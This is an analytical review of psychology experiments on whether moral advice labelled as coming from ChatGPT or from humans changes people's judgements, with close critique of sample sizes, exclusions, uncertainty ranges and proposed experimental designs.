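Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 US residents but analysed the answers of only 767. At the end of the questionnaire they asked who had given the advice and which side it had taken, and dropped everyone who got either answer wrong. They had announced this rule before collecting the data, so they didn't choose it to suit the results. The rule is also reasonable, because someone who never noticed the ChatGPT label can't show whether the label matters.

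Still, the rule means the results describe attentive readers. People who skimmed the advice were probably influenced less by it, so the average effect on everyone who saw the screenshot was probably smaller.

A more serious problem is that the questions came after the judgement, and people may remember advice better when they agree with it. Suppose 100 people read advice in favour of pushing and it has no effect, so that 50 approve and 50 disapprove. Later, half of those who approve remember the advice correctly, but only 30% of those who disapprove do. The researchers would keep 25 people who approve and 15 who don't, and would report 62.5% approval. If the reverse happened among people who read advice against pushing, their approval would be 37.5%. The results would show a gap of 25 points between the groups, even though the advice hadn't changed anyone's judgement.

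The recall rates in this example are invented, but they imply that 40% of people pass the check, which is close to the real 41%. Even a bias this strong would account for only about two-thirds of the gap under the ChatGPT label and less than half of the gap under the human label. The exclusions may well have made the effect look larger than it was, but they are unlikely to have created it. Other researchers who lost very few participants have also found that people move towards the advice.

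### Did people notice the influence?

When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. That could be roughly right, even with a gap of 38 points between the two groups. A gap that size can arise if about 19% of the people in each group change their answer, which leaves about 81% who don't.

The researchers then got better evidence by working out from the replies what each person believed they would have said without advice, and comparing the two groups. The advice was assigned at random, so if people had known how it affected them, these imagined judgements would have been about the same in both groups. Instead, they differed in line with the advice, under both labels and in both dilemmas. Some people who had changed their minds must have thought they had held their new view all along.

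In three of the four comparisons, the imagined judgements differed about as much as the real ones. In the fourth, the bridge dilemma with advice attributed to a human, people discounted part of the advice's effect. Perhaps people find it easier to admit being swayed by a moral advisor than by a chatbot. Participants also thought other people were more suggestible than themselves, estimating that only 67% of others would have judged the same without advice. 79% of participants considered themselves more ethical than the others.

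### Promises, parties and parked cars

Landes and colleagues tested whether advice also affects judgments about everyday dilemmas. In Study 1, they recruited 202 people in the UK and excluded 13 who failed an attention check, leaving 189. Each participant judged six cases, including one about a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle and another about whether to skip a birthday party to see a favourite band.

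GPT-4o wrote four sentences in favour of each option. The egoistic advice about the laptop described the higher price as a fair market opportunity, suggested uses for the extra $100 and said the uncle would understand. The altruistic advice said that keeping the promise would build trust and be more fulfilling than the money. The researchers attributed the text either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields", a philosopher with a PhD. After reading it, participants moved a slider between the egoistic option (-50) and the altruistic option (50).

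People who read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic than people who read altruistic advice. Among people who saw the ChatGPT label, the advice made a significant difference in three dilemmas (the laptop, a used car and a parking accident) but not in the other three. Study 1 had no group without advice and collected judgements only once, so it can't show whether the egoistic advice, the altruistic advice or both changed people's answers. In their second study, Landes and colleagues asked for judgements before and after the advice and found that answers moved in both directions.

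The label made no significant difference to the answers, but it affected what people thought of the adviser. They rated the philosopher's reliability at 57.6 out of 100 and ChatGPT's at 51.1. The gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, close to the penalty that Myers and Everett found for AI advisers. People also rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but only when the advice was altruistic; they rated advisers who recommended the selfish option low under either label.

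The quality ratings are the clearest evidence that people's opinion of advice may have little to do with its influence. Participants rated the quality of the altruistic advice 79 out of 100 and the egoistic advice 39, with no difference between the labels. Yet in the second study, people moved towards the egoistic advice after reading it.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

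Landes and colleagues write that participants were "equally persuaded" by the AI, but Study 1 is too small to establish that. The interaction tests whether the advice has a larger effect under one label than under the other. The estimated difference was 2 points (p = 0.70). Their figures imply a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from 9 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

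That range is wide, given that the whole effect of the advice is about 13 points. The data are consistent with equal influence, but also with ChatGPT moving people only half as far as the philosopher does, or considerably further. To show that two advisers are equally persuasive, researchers have to decide what difference would be too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Narrowing the uncertainty to 3 points either way would take roughly 2,400 people with this design.

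The contrast between trust and influence in Study 1 is also less certain than it looks. The difference in reliability ratings comes from comparing everyone who saw one label with everyone who saw the other. The interaction compares the effect of advice in one group with its effect in the other, which is harder to estimate precisely. Study 1 could therefore have detected a modest difference in the ratings but missed one of similar size in the judgements. Landes and colleagues also did not preregister Study 1, though they preregistered the next two studies.

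### Larger tests of the label

The closest large experiment makes a big difference between the effects of AI and human labels less likely, although it tested political messages rather than advice on personal morality. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and gave a third no label. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's attitudes shifted.

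The broadest evidence on moral advice comes from *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg that reports four online experiments with German speakers, many of them students. As in the earlier studies, ChatGPT wrote the advice for both labels, but Wolff's first two experiments added a group who received no advice.

Wolff's Study 2 used 20 everyday dilemmas from the same collection as Landes and colleagues' six, with a combined sample of 754. According to its statistical model, a typical person facing a typical dilemma would choose the egoistic option 37% of the time without advice. Altruistic advice lowered this to 31% when it was labelled as coming from an AI and 27% when it was labelled as coming from humans. Egoistic advice raised it to 50% and 47% respectively. The gap between the effects of altruistic and egoistic advice was therefore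 about 19 points with the AI label and 20 with the human label. The human advice was presented as the majority view in a survey, so the study compared AI with ordinary people, not with an expert.

In that experiment, people followed altruistic advice more often when they thought it came from humans, but only if the dilemma involved a stranger or someone else socially distant. Wolff had expected a human advantage in dilemmas about friends and family, but found none. Since the advantage with strangers was unpredicted and was one result among many tests, it could easily be a fluke. It's also possible that people give more weight to a recommendation to be generous to strangers when it expresses what other people expect.

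In Study 3, 361 participants judged two life-and-death dilemmas and two everyday ones. For each dilemma, they read one piece of advice from an AI and one from a human, whose photograph appeared beside it. When the advisers agreed, participants' judgments differed by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point slider depending on which option the advisers recommended. If people secretly gave the human more weight, they should have sided with the human when the advisers disagreed.

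Across the four dilemmas, participants sided with the AI about as often as with the human (361 times and 352 times), and in the remaining cases they left the slider in the middle. This is stronger evidence of equal influence than Landes and colleagues' Study 1, because a consistent preference of even ten percentage points would probably have shown up. Participants tended to side with whichever adviser they rated as more helpful, but they gave those ratings after deciding, so they may have rated an adviser as more helpful because they already agreed with that adviser.

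### Which advice moves people?

At least in sacrificial dilemmas, the content of the advice affected people's choices more than whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Wolff's Study 1 had 1,168 participants, who either received no advice or read deontological advice on some dilemmas and utilitarian advice on others. Without advice, people chose the deontological option an estimated 42% of the time. With deontological advice, the estimate rose to 56% if they thought an AI had written it and 57% if they thought a human expert had. With utilitarian advice, it barely changed, at 42% for the AI and 44% for the human expert.

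Wolff suggests that the utilitarian advice failed because it came with reasons. Explaining why one person should die for the others may draw attention to the killing and make people recoil. But Krügel and colleagues' participants also read arguments along with the recommendation, and a majority of those advised to push the stranger approved of doing so. The study had no group without advice, but most people normally disapprove of pushing, so the utilitarian advice must have caused much of that approval. *Justification optional*, their follow-up, found that people accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, which is also no evidence that reasons put people off.

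The two results therefore conflict, possibly because the dilemmas differed. Krügel and colleagues used two versions of one problem, while Wolff averaged over eight quite different ones. Two of the eight were practical choices with no moral conflict, such as whether to take a train or a bus, and it's hard to say what deontological advice would be in such cases. Utilitarian advice could also have worked well in one dilemma without this showing in the average. The heavy exclusions in the earlier experiment may also have exaggerated its effect.

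In Study 4, people made a decision, read advice from an AI or a human, and then decided again. Wolff found that opposing advice made people substantially less likely to keep their first answer, and that AI and human advice had similar effects. In sacrificial dilemmas, people who had first chosen the utilitarian option were the most likely to change their answer. This fits the result of Study 1, since the advice that opposed their choice was deontological.

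There is no such imbalance in everyday dilemmas, where people were at least as easy to talk into the selfish option as the generous one. Compared with the group who received no advice in Wolff's study, altruistic advice shifted choices by about 6 to 11 percentage points and egoistic advice by about 9 to 12. Wolff describes altruistic advice as more persuasive because people followed it more often. The comparison with the no-advice group is fairer, because most people choose the altruistic option anyway and many of those who followed the advice would have done the same without it.

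### How large is the effect?

The table shows how far apart people ended up after opposite advice. Wolff's figures are converted from the odds in the statistical models.

| Experiment | What was measured | Gap with human label | Gap with AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues, bridge dilemma | Share who approved of pushing | 55 points | 38 points |
| Follow-up by the same team | Share who approved of pushing | 57 points | 43 points |
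| Landes and colleagues, Study 1 | Position on a 100-point slider | About 13 points | No clear difference |
| Wolff, Study 1 | Share who chose the deontological option | 12 points | 14 points |
| Wolff, Study 2 | Share who chose the egoistic option | 20 points | 19 points |

The bridge dilemma is atypical. Ostermaier, one of the researchers, told Jørgensen (2023), in *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*, that he had a "hunch" that this was because people are easier to influence when they are unsure what to do. That is plausible, but Wolff's Study 1 doesn't support it, since people followed advice about as often in the most agonising dilemmas as in the easy ones.

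Outside the bridge dilemma, most people who read moral advice don't change their answer. A 19-point gap can arise if about one person in ten changes their answer in each group. The effect on one reader is small, but it could matter if millions of people ask the same chatbot similar questions and its advice leans the same way each time.

People do not simply disregard moral advice when it is labelled as coming from an AI. In everyday dilemmas, it seems to influence them about as much as the same advice from a human, and Wolff's study, which pitted the two directly against each other, makes a large difference unlikely. The strongest evidence that human advice has more influence comes from the bridge dilemma. The AI's advice was somewhat less persuasive there in both experiments, but it still led most people to approve of an act that most people normally reject.

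## Why does advice from a less trusted adviser still persuade?

People trust an AI's moral advice a little less than a human's, but outside the bridge dilemma there is little sign that it influences them less. Researchers have considered three explanations of how advice changes people's minds, and each predicts something different.

The simplest explanation for why moral advice persuades is that people treat a recommendation from an adviser they consider competent and well-meaning as evidence of what is right. If so, advisers they rate more highly should persuade them more, and an adviser they think useless should hardly persuade them at all.

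Alternatively, the reasons given with the advice may convince people, since a reason can be good even if they distrust the adviser who gives it. If so, the adviser's reputation should matter little, but the advice should lose most of its effect when it comes without reasons.

Landes and colleagues favour the "good enough" heuristic. They think people accept a recommendation because the adviser made it, as long as a quick look at the text turns up nothing obviously wrong. They compare this to using an LLM to write computer code or a tricky but unimportant email, where the user checks that the result won't obviously backfire but doesn't judge whether it is good. If people treat moral advice this way, the adviser's record should make little difference. Good reasons should add little to a bare recommendation, but ridiculous ones should stop the advice from persuading people.

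### Two routes to persuasion

In 1986 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguished two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people think about the issue itself. On the peripheral route, they respond to cues such as the speaker's expertise. People are more likely to take the central route when they care about the question and have the time and energy to think about it.

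People can be persuaded by the reasons for a piece of advice and by their trust in the adviser at the same time. Landes and colleagues give the example of a friend who advises against buying an expensive mountain bike. The buyer may change her mind partly because she only needs to cycle five flat miles to work, and partly because she trusts her friend.

Wolff thinks moral advice mostly works on the peripheral route, as a shortcut that replaces a hard question with the easier one of whether to follow a recommendation. His first study provides some evidence for this, since advice made high-conflict dilemmas feel easier and reduced people's sense of responsibility in lower-conflict ones. Wolff also takes the similar effects of AI and human advice as support. That inference is shaky, because the credibility of the source is the standard example of a peripheral cue. People who aren't thinking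 hard should be *more* responsive to a label that says an expert wrote the advice. If they are using a shortcut, it must depend little on the label.

Landes and colleagues' version avoids this problem because the cue is in the advice itself. A fluent, relevant paragraph looks like competent advice whoever wrote it, and people accept it unless they notice a defeater, the philosophical term for something that takes away a person's justification for a belief. If a sign says that a pharmacy closes at eight, and you then notice that the sign is five years old, you no longer have a good reason to believe that it closes at eight, but you haven't learned that it closes at some other time. Other defeaters are evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as finding the door locked at seven.

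### An adviser with a record of nonsense

Landes and colleagues' Study 2 tested whether an adviser's record matters. The analysis covered 490 people in the UK, who each judged either the laptop case or one about a used car, mixed in with five other dilemmas. The researchers then introduced "AdviceAI" as an experimental system whose answers participants would help to rate. It was really GPT-4o, instructed to give very useful advice to half the participants and advice that "looks useful but is actually not useful at all" to the other half.

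Participants asked AdviceAI two questions of their own and then read its advice on one of the extra dilemmas. When one person asked the useless version what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended choosing an anthem for the project, daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Another participant complained to the useful version about lazy co-workers, and it suggested meeting privately with the manager and giving specific examples.

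Participants rated the quality of the useful version at 38 and the useless one at -33, on a scale from -50 to 50. The gap was 3.44 standard deviations, so the two sets of ratings barely overlapped. This gap was more than ten times the gap in trust that earlier experiments found between human and AI advisers.

Participants then saw their original dilemma again, with four sentences of selfish or altruistic advice that the researchers had prepared in advance and used for both versions of AdviceAI. Selfish advice moved answers about 18 points in the selfish direction with either version. Altruistic advice moved them about 6 points the other way after the useful version and 11 after the useless one. The two kinds of advice therefore moved answers 24 points apart when AdviceAI's earlier answers had been good, and 29 points apart when they had been nonsense.

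The useless version had 5 points more influence than the useful one, the opposite of what we would expect if people followed advisers they rate highly, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.30). The standard error implies a plausible range from 15 points more influence for the useless version to about 5 points more for the useful one. Even if the useful version did have 5 points more influence, its good record would account for only about a fifth of the advice's effect. Participants whose AI had talked nonsense followed its advice as far as the others did, but said just afterwards that they were less willing to follow it.

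The final piece of advice partly restored participants' opinion of the useless version of AdviceAI. When they rated AdviceAI again at the end, the useless version's average had risen from -33 to about 1, while the useful version's had slipped to about 30. We don't know what participants thought when they answered the dilemma, but the gap between the two versions' final ratings was still 1.11 standard deviations, about four times the usual gap between human and AI advisers. If people do revise their opinion of an adviser after four sensible sentences, that also suggests they respond more to the text in front of them than to the adviser's record.

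Other researchers have found similar mismatches between ratings and influence. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) cites an experiment by Aydin and Malle in which human and AI legal advisers were equally persuasive, although people trusted the humans more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a donation with an AI or a human. They rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing, but neither adviser changed what people gave.

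### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Study 2 leaves open whether people weighed the reasons or accepted the recommendation because it looked sensible. Study 3 separated these possibilities by changing the reasons. All 663 participants, again in the UK, used the useful version of AdviceAI and at the end received selfish advice, which had moved people further in Study 2.

One group read the selfish advice from Study 2 with its reasons. Another read a recommendation to sell for more money without reasons, padded to the same length with a neutral retelling of the story. The third group read absurd reasons: that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, that aliens might abduct the seller to reward his shrewdness, and that "mythical fortune-telling squirrels" predict he will become a legend.

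The bare recommendation moved answers 6.94 points towards the selfish option. The absurd reasons moved them 6.93 points away from it.

Landes and colleagues report one combined result for people who received a recommendation with good reasons and people who received one without reasons. Together, the two groups moved from 25.3 to 16.9 on the altruistic side of the scale, an average of 8.4 points. The group without reasons moved 6.94 points. Since the groups were almost equal in size, the group with good reasons must have moved about 2 × 8.4 − 6.94 = 9.9 points.

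The difference of roughly 3 points was not significant, and Landes and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of advice were equally persuasive, but the data are less decisive. Working back from the reported statistics, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points, which gives a plausible range of -1 to 7. The reasons may therefore have added nothing, or they may have doubled the effect of the recommendation. Reliably detecting a true difference of 3 points would take more than 800 people in each group, nearly four times as many as the study had. The experiment gives good evidence that a recommendation can persuade without reasons, but only weak evidence that adding reasons has no effect.

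Many readers probably also found the arguments in Study 3 weak. The study compared a bare recommendation with one that came with arguments, but it used only the selfish advice. In the researchers' first study, readers thought much less of that advice than of the altruistic advice. The altruistic advice would have been a better test of whether good reasons persuade.

A bare recommendation may also lead people to think of reasons themselves. The appeal of an extra $100 is obvious, so a reader told to sell to the new buyer might reconsider that option and find the case for it stronger than he first thought. He would then be on the central route, but with his own arguments. But this can't easily explain why the supplied reasons added so little. Participants said the version with good reasons raised more considerations they hadn't thought of, which should have given it an advantage, and perhaps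 the 3 points reflect that.

Participants' accounts of their own thinking didn't match their answers well. People who read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but they changed their answers only slightly more than those who read none. Participants also tended to reject the idea that AdviceAI's recommendation was itself a reason to change their answer. They seem to have believed that they were taking the central route, weighing reasons, even when the advice gave none.

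### What the absurd reasons show

The difference of almost 14 points between absurd reasons and no reasons is the best evidence that people check the advice at all. Together with Study 2, it suggests that they check each piece separately, because nonsense in the final advice reversed its effect while nonsense in earlier answers didn't weaken it.

The reversal is harder to explain than a loss of influence. If the squirrels had only made AdviceAI seem unreliable this time, people should have ignored it and stayed near their original answers. They may have taken the silliness as a sign that the selfish option had no better defence, or they may have wanted to distance themselves from it. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted the reversal and say it should be interpreted cautiously.

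The shift in people's answers may also have little to do with the advice. Someone who considers the uncle twice may become more generous the second time, and no group in Study 3 answered twice without advice. If people drifted 4 points in the altruistic direction by themselves, the bare recommendation would have moved them 11 points, the good reasons 14, and the absurd reasons only 3. The differences between the groups stay the same whatever the drift, so the absurd reasons clearly hurt the advice, but whether they backfired is uncertain. Study 2 doesn't have this problem, because comparing selfish with altruistic advice cancels any drift that both groups share.

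Study 3 also doesn't show how closely people check advice. Its bad advice mentioned squirrels, which real chatbots seldom do. A more realistic failure would be a fluent paragraph that gets a fact about the case wrong or ignores the man's promise. If people use the "good enough" heuristic, such advice should still persuade them, but Landes and colleagues didn't test this.

Studies 2 and 3 also used only two dilemmas, which the researchers chose because the advice had worked on them in Study 1. The size of the effects may therefore not be typical of everyday dilemmas. The participants were in the UK, and people elsewhere may respond differently.

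### Removing the arguments from the bridge dilemma

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested the same idea independently in *Justification optional*, their follow-up to the first ChatGPT experiment. They used two of ChatGPT's old answers about sacrificing one person to save five, one for and one against. For half the groups, they deleted the argument and left only the recommendation. The preprint, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, reports the share of people who then approved of pushing the stranger off the bridge.

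| Source label and advice | Approval after advice to push | Approval after advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Under both labels, the gap was slightly wider when the advice came without an argument. Averaged over the two labels, it was about 6 points wider, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the arguments are unlikely to have added more than 3 points to a gap of over 50. This is stronger evidence than Study 3 that reasons contribute little, at least in this dilemma. But the researchers again excluded everyone who misremembered the advice or its source, which may distort the comparison. The advice with arguments was also longer than the advice without them, whereas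 Landes and colleagues kept the length about the same.

Krügel and colleagues instead suggest that people welcome almost any advice as a way out of a moral dilemma, which is unpleasant because every option is bad. If so, people should accept even bad reasons, and advice should work best when the choice is most distressing, neither of which follows from the "good enough" heuristic. But advice changed people's answers in the laptop case, which is hardly distressing, and they didn't accept the reason about squirrels. Wolff also found that people followed advice about as often in easy dilemmas as in agonising ones. A wish to escape may still add to the effect of advice in the bridge dilemma, where that effect is unusually large.

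Krügel and colleagues also suspect that people find advice plausible because they have followed it. Among participants who followed the advice, those who saw the ChatGPT label rated their adviser's moral authority lower but the advice itself as more plausible, although the text was identical under both labels. When the advice came with an argument, the plausibility ratings were 4.31 with the ChatGPT label and 3.79 without it, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers suggest that people followed a chatbot they didn't consider an authority, then justified this to themselves by deciding that the advice made sense.

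The researchers think it unlikely that people found the advice plausible first and then followed it, because the labels were assigned at random. But this comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. If people follow a chatbot only when its advice seems sensible, but follow a moral advisor more readily, then the chatbot's followers will give higher plausibility ratings even without any self-justification. A study could distinguish these two explanations by having some people rate the advice before making their judgement.

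### A contrary result

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that giving reasons made a large difference. They work at a Moscow neuroscience laboratory that belongs to the Russian bank Sberbank. Their 165 participants answered 18 trolley-style dilemmas. In two of the groups, participants first heard each dilemma answered by a synthetic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI. One group heard only its answers, while the other also heard a sentence or two appealing to an ethical principle, such as minimising harm. On 12 of the dilemmas, the voice was scripted to choose an option that went against accepted norms.

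People who heard the AI's reasons conformed more than people who heard only its answers, by 0.80 standard deviations. According to the researchers, an AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as a unanimous group played by six of the researchers' collaborators on a video call.

The groups were small, and the paper's description of its measure is confusing. The paper scores answers by their distance from a baseline taken from the control group, who heard no advice, but it counts answers close to that baseline as conforming. If that description were literally correct, the result would mean the opposite.

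If the result holds, it needn't contradict the "good enough" heuristic. The AI's answers in the Moscow experiment were meant to sound wrong. Even with a light check, people may reject a bare recommendation to do something odd, but accept it when it mentions "the principle of double effect", whether or not they follow the argument. The reasons would then work as a peripheral cue. An experiment could test this by giving some people a principle that sounds learned but has no bearing on the case. If it persuades as well as a relevant principle, people aren't weighing the reasons they're given.

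### Advice that fits what people already believe

Perhaps people accept advice when it agrees with them. In three preregistered experiments, Liu and Moore tested how 804 people responded to AI verdicts that suited or offended their politics. In their stories, an AI detects that a judge or a loan manager has been making unusual decisions. For example, one loan manager has rejected more mortgage applications from same-sex couples, and one judge has ruled unusually often against companies in pollution cases. Participants said how much they trusted the AI and whether they supported action against the judge or manager.

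Participants were more willing to act on a verdict that suited their politics. The effect was modest, and in the first two experiments it was stronger among people on the left, although Liu and Moore had expected the opposite. In the third experiment, people with a generally positive view of AI trusted its verdicts more but were no more willing to have the accused suspended. What makes people trust an AI may therefore partly differ from what makes them act on its output.

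Agreement alone can't explain persuasion, because advice that confirms someone's view doesn't change it. In Landes and colleagues' Study 3, the average participant started well on the altruistic side and moved towards selfish advice. People could still check advice more strictly when it conflicts with their prior beliefs. Liu and Moore's experiments can't show whether they do, because the AI detected statistical patterns and gave no moral advice, and the experiments didn't measure whether anyone changed a judgement.

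People's prior beliefs may explain their trust ratings better than they explain the advice's influence. Landes and colleagues' participants trusted AdviceAI more when its advice was altruistic, which was the side most people already favoured. If agreement raises trust, but influence depends on a light check of the advice, then trust ratings will often be a poor guide to influence.

Wolff's related theory is that advice persuades best when it matches accepted norms such as helping others and not harming them. This fits his finding that utilitarian advice failed in sacrificial dilemmas, but not Landes and colleagues' Study 2, in which selfish advice changed answers by 22 points on average and altruistic advice by 15. Part of that difference may come from the scale, since someone who starts at 25 can move 75 points in the selfish direction but only 25 in the altruistic one. Even so, altruistic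 advice shows no sign of the advantage that Wolff's theory predicts.

### Do matching reasons make an adviser more attractive?

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that people care a great deal about the reasons given for advice. The researchers asked 121 people in the US and the UK about their values, then showed them advice from three chatbots on each of eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user must choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing a presentation for work. If a participant values caring for others above achievement, one chatbot tells her to go to the party because being there shows that she cares. Another gives the same advice, but because going will strengthen her reputation. The third tells her to stay at home, because caring for her friend also means not overextending herself.

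Participants said which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision. 40% of the time, they chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite option. They chose the one that matched both their values and the option those values favoured 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the option 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative that is based on what they care about.

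The same numbers could appear even if participants ignored the chatbots' reasons. Two of the three chatbots always recommended the same option. If participants looked only at the recommendation and preferred that option 60% of the time, they would have no basis for choosing between those two chatbots, so each would get 30% and the third would get 40%. The actual split was almost exactly this. The best test of whether reasons mattered is to compare the two chatbots that made the same recommendation, and the difference between them was 1.9 points and not significant.

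The researchers also inferred from the questionnaire which option each person would favour, instead of asking them. Someone who values caring for others might still want to stay at home and prepare. The experiment also provides little evidence about persuasion either way, because choosing whom to ask isn't the same as changing one's mind. It does show how much stated reliance depends on the chatbot's job. Participants wanted none of the chatbots 12% of the time when they imagined consulting them on new problems, and 38% of the time when they imagined letting one act for them.

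### Answering as the experimenter seems to want

Participants may also guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. This was easy in Landes and colleagues' Studies 2 and 3, where people answered a question, read advice from an AI they were supposedly helping to test, and then saw the same question again. A cooperative participant might well have concluded that they were supposed to change their answer.

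A wish to oblige could produce nearly all of these results. Participants who want to oblige have no reason to care about AdviceAI's record. They also don't need the advice to be explained, because a recommendation alone shows which answer is expected. Absurd explanations might suggest that they are expected to disagree.

There is some evidence that participants weren't following the advice just to please the researchers. In the first study and in the bridge experiments, people judged each case only once, so they had no earlier answer to revise, though they could still have guessed that they were expected to follow the advice. Participants who wanted to please might also have said that the advice had helped them, but in Study 3 they mostly said that it hadn't affected their answer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of 53 people, found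 shifts after conversations with a persuasive chatbot but none after conversations with a control chatbot. The participants didn't know that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so they are very unlikely to have changed their answers to oblige. A wish to please could still explain part of a 7-point movement on a slider.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would use dilemmas in which people can't easily think of the decisive consideration themselves. Some participants would read only a recommendation, some only reasons favouring one option, and others both. Another group would get a recommendation and be told, truthfully, that a computer had picked it at random. In their preprint, Krügel and colleagues liken following ChatGPT's inconsistent advice to tossing a coin, and this group's advice would actually be random. A group without advice would show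 how much answers change on their own. Later the same day, everyone would judge the same case again in a survey that seemed to come from a different research team.

| If people mainly… | Recommendation alone | Reasons alone | Random recommendation | Later survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weigh the reasons they read | Little effect | Large effect | Little effect | Effect remains |
| accept what looks good enough | Large effect | Little effect | Little effect | Effect remains |
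| think of reasons themselves | Some effect | Large effect | Some effect | Effect remains |
| try to please the researchers | Large effect | Large effect | Hard to predict | Effect disappears |

The random recommendation matters most for the "good enough" heuristic. People who know that a computer picked an option by chance have no reason to treat the recommendation as evidence, but they can still reconsider the option. If they shifted their judgements as far towards a random recommendation as towards ordinary advice, they would not be deferring to the adviser.

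One more group should read fluent advice containing a serious mistake, such as the claim that the uncle had already bought another laptop. Readers who check only for obvious nonsense would accept this advice, but careful readers would notice that it contradicts the story. The experiment would need six groups of about 800 people, or around 4,800 participants, more than two and a half times as many as Krügel and colleagues recruited for their first study.

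## Do the effects last, and do they reach behaviour?

A conversation with an AI can change people's moral judgements for at least two weeks if the AI consistently argues from one moral theory. AI can also change what people do, but in the clear cases the model was told to persuade people, or the advice was to lie for money. People who simply discussed a donation with a chatbot gave about as much as people who didn't discuss it with anyone.

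In most of the experiments on written advice, participants gave a judgement within minutes of reading a single short text. Chatbot users can reply, return another day, and then act on the advice or ignore it, so those experiments leave out much of what matters in ordinary life.

### Twenty dilemmas with a chatbot that takes sides

The best evidence on how long the effects last comes from *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built two chatbots from GPT-4o, giving one deontological principles and the other utilitarian ones. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, usually in two or three exchanges, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

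Someone who approves of pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five people may care a great deal about the five or very little about the stranger. Lyu and colleagues separated these possibilities with process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. It gives each person a utilitarian score, U, and a deontological score, D, and a chatbot can raise one without lowering the other. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so utilitarians accept it and deontologists reject it. In the other ten, it does too little good to justify the harm, and both reject it. U is the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the second set minus the share she rejects in the first. D is the share she rejects in the first set divided by 1 − U. If she rejects six of the ten acts in the first set and nine of the ten in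 the second, then U = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and D = 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86.

In the first study, each chatbot raised the score that matched its own principles by a little over 0.8 on a standardised scale and left the other score about the same. Two weeks later, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot still had 72% of their gain, and those who had talked to the utilitarian one still had 81%.

Judging the same dilemmas three times might itself change people's answers, so it is safer to compare the two groups. Straight after the conversations, they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. After two weeks, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. About two-fifths of the deontological difference had gone, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. The deontological score fell by 0.23 and the utilitarian score by 0.16. These falls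 are too similar to show that either shift lasts longer, although Lyu and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian one does because only the deontological fall was significant.

Lyu and colleagues think people had internalised the chatbots' arguments. But people may instead have remembered their own earlier verdicts, since the dilemmas were the same each time. Someone who recalls deciding that a killing in one dilemma was wrong can repeat that verdict without having changed her principles.

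Their second study gives some evidence that the change spreads to new questions. In it, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas, either alone or with one of the chatbots, and then gave their views on 11 proposed policies. The deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations compared with judging alone. People with higher scores tended to like the policies less, and Lyu and colleagues estimate that, by raising these scores, the chatbot lowered agreement with ten of the policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The ten included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists, which people of few political outlooks would oppose as a group. The researchers suggest that deontological thinking makes people wary of endorsing anything that might be wrong, so they prefer to leave things as they are. The utilitarian chatbot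 had no comparable effect on policy views.

The evidence for the policy result is weaker than for the dilemmas, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random but couldn't assign participants' deontology scores. A cautious person might score high on deontology and dislike new policies for the same reason, and the estimate would then overstate the chatbot's effect. Participants also gave their views straight after the conversations, and they reported how they would vote rather than actually voting.

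### Did the effect grow over two weeks?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* claims that the effects of a five-minute conversation grew stronger over the next two weeks. Its 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, had an average age of 23. They rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a teacher used a ruler to hit the hand of a student who had fallen asleep. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot and then rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the acts once more about two weeks later.

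The chatbot was instructed to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, without revealing which it was arguing for. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. Only 26 people heard arguments for strictness. Their average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation and was 4.67 two weeks later. The change over those two weeks was not statistically significant in either group, so the study doesn't show that the effect grew.

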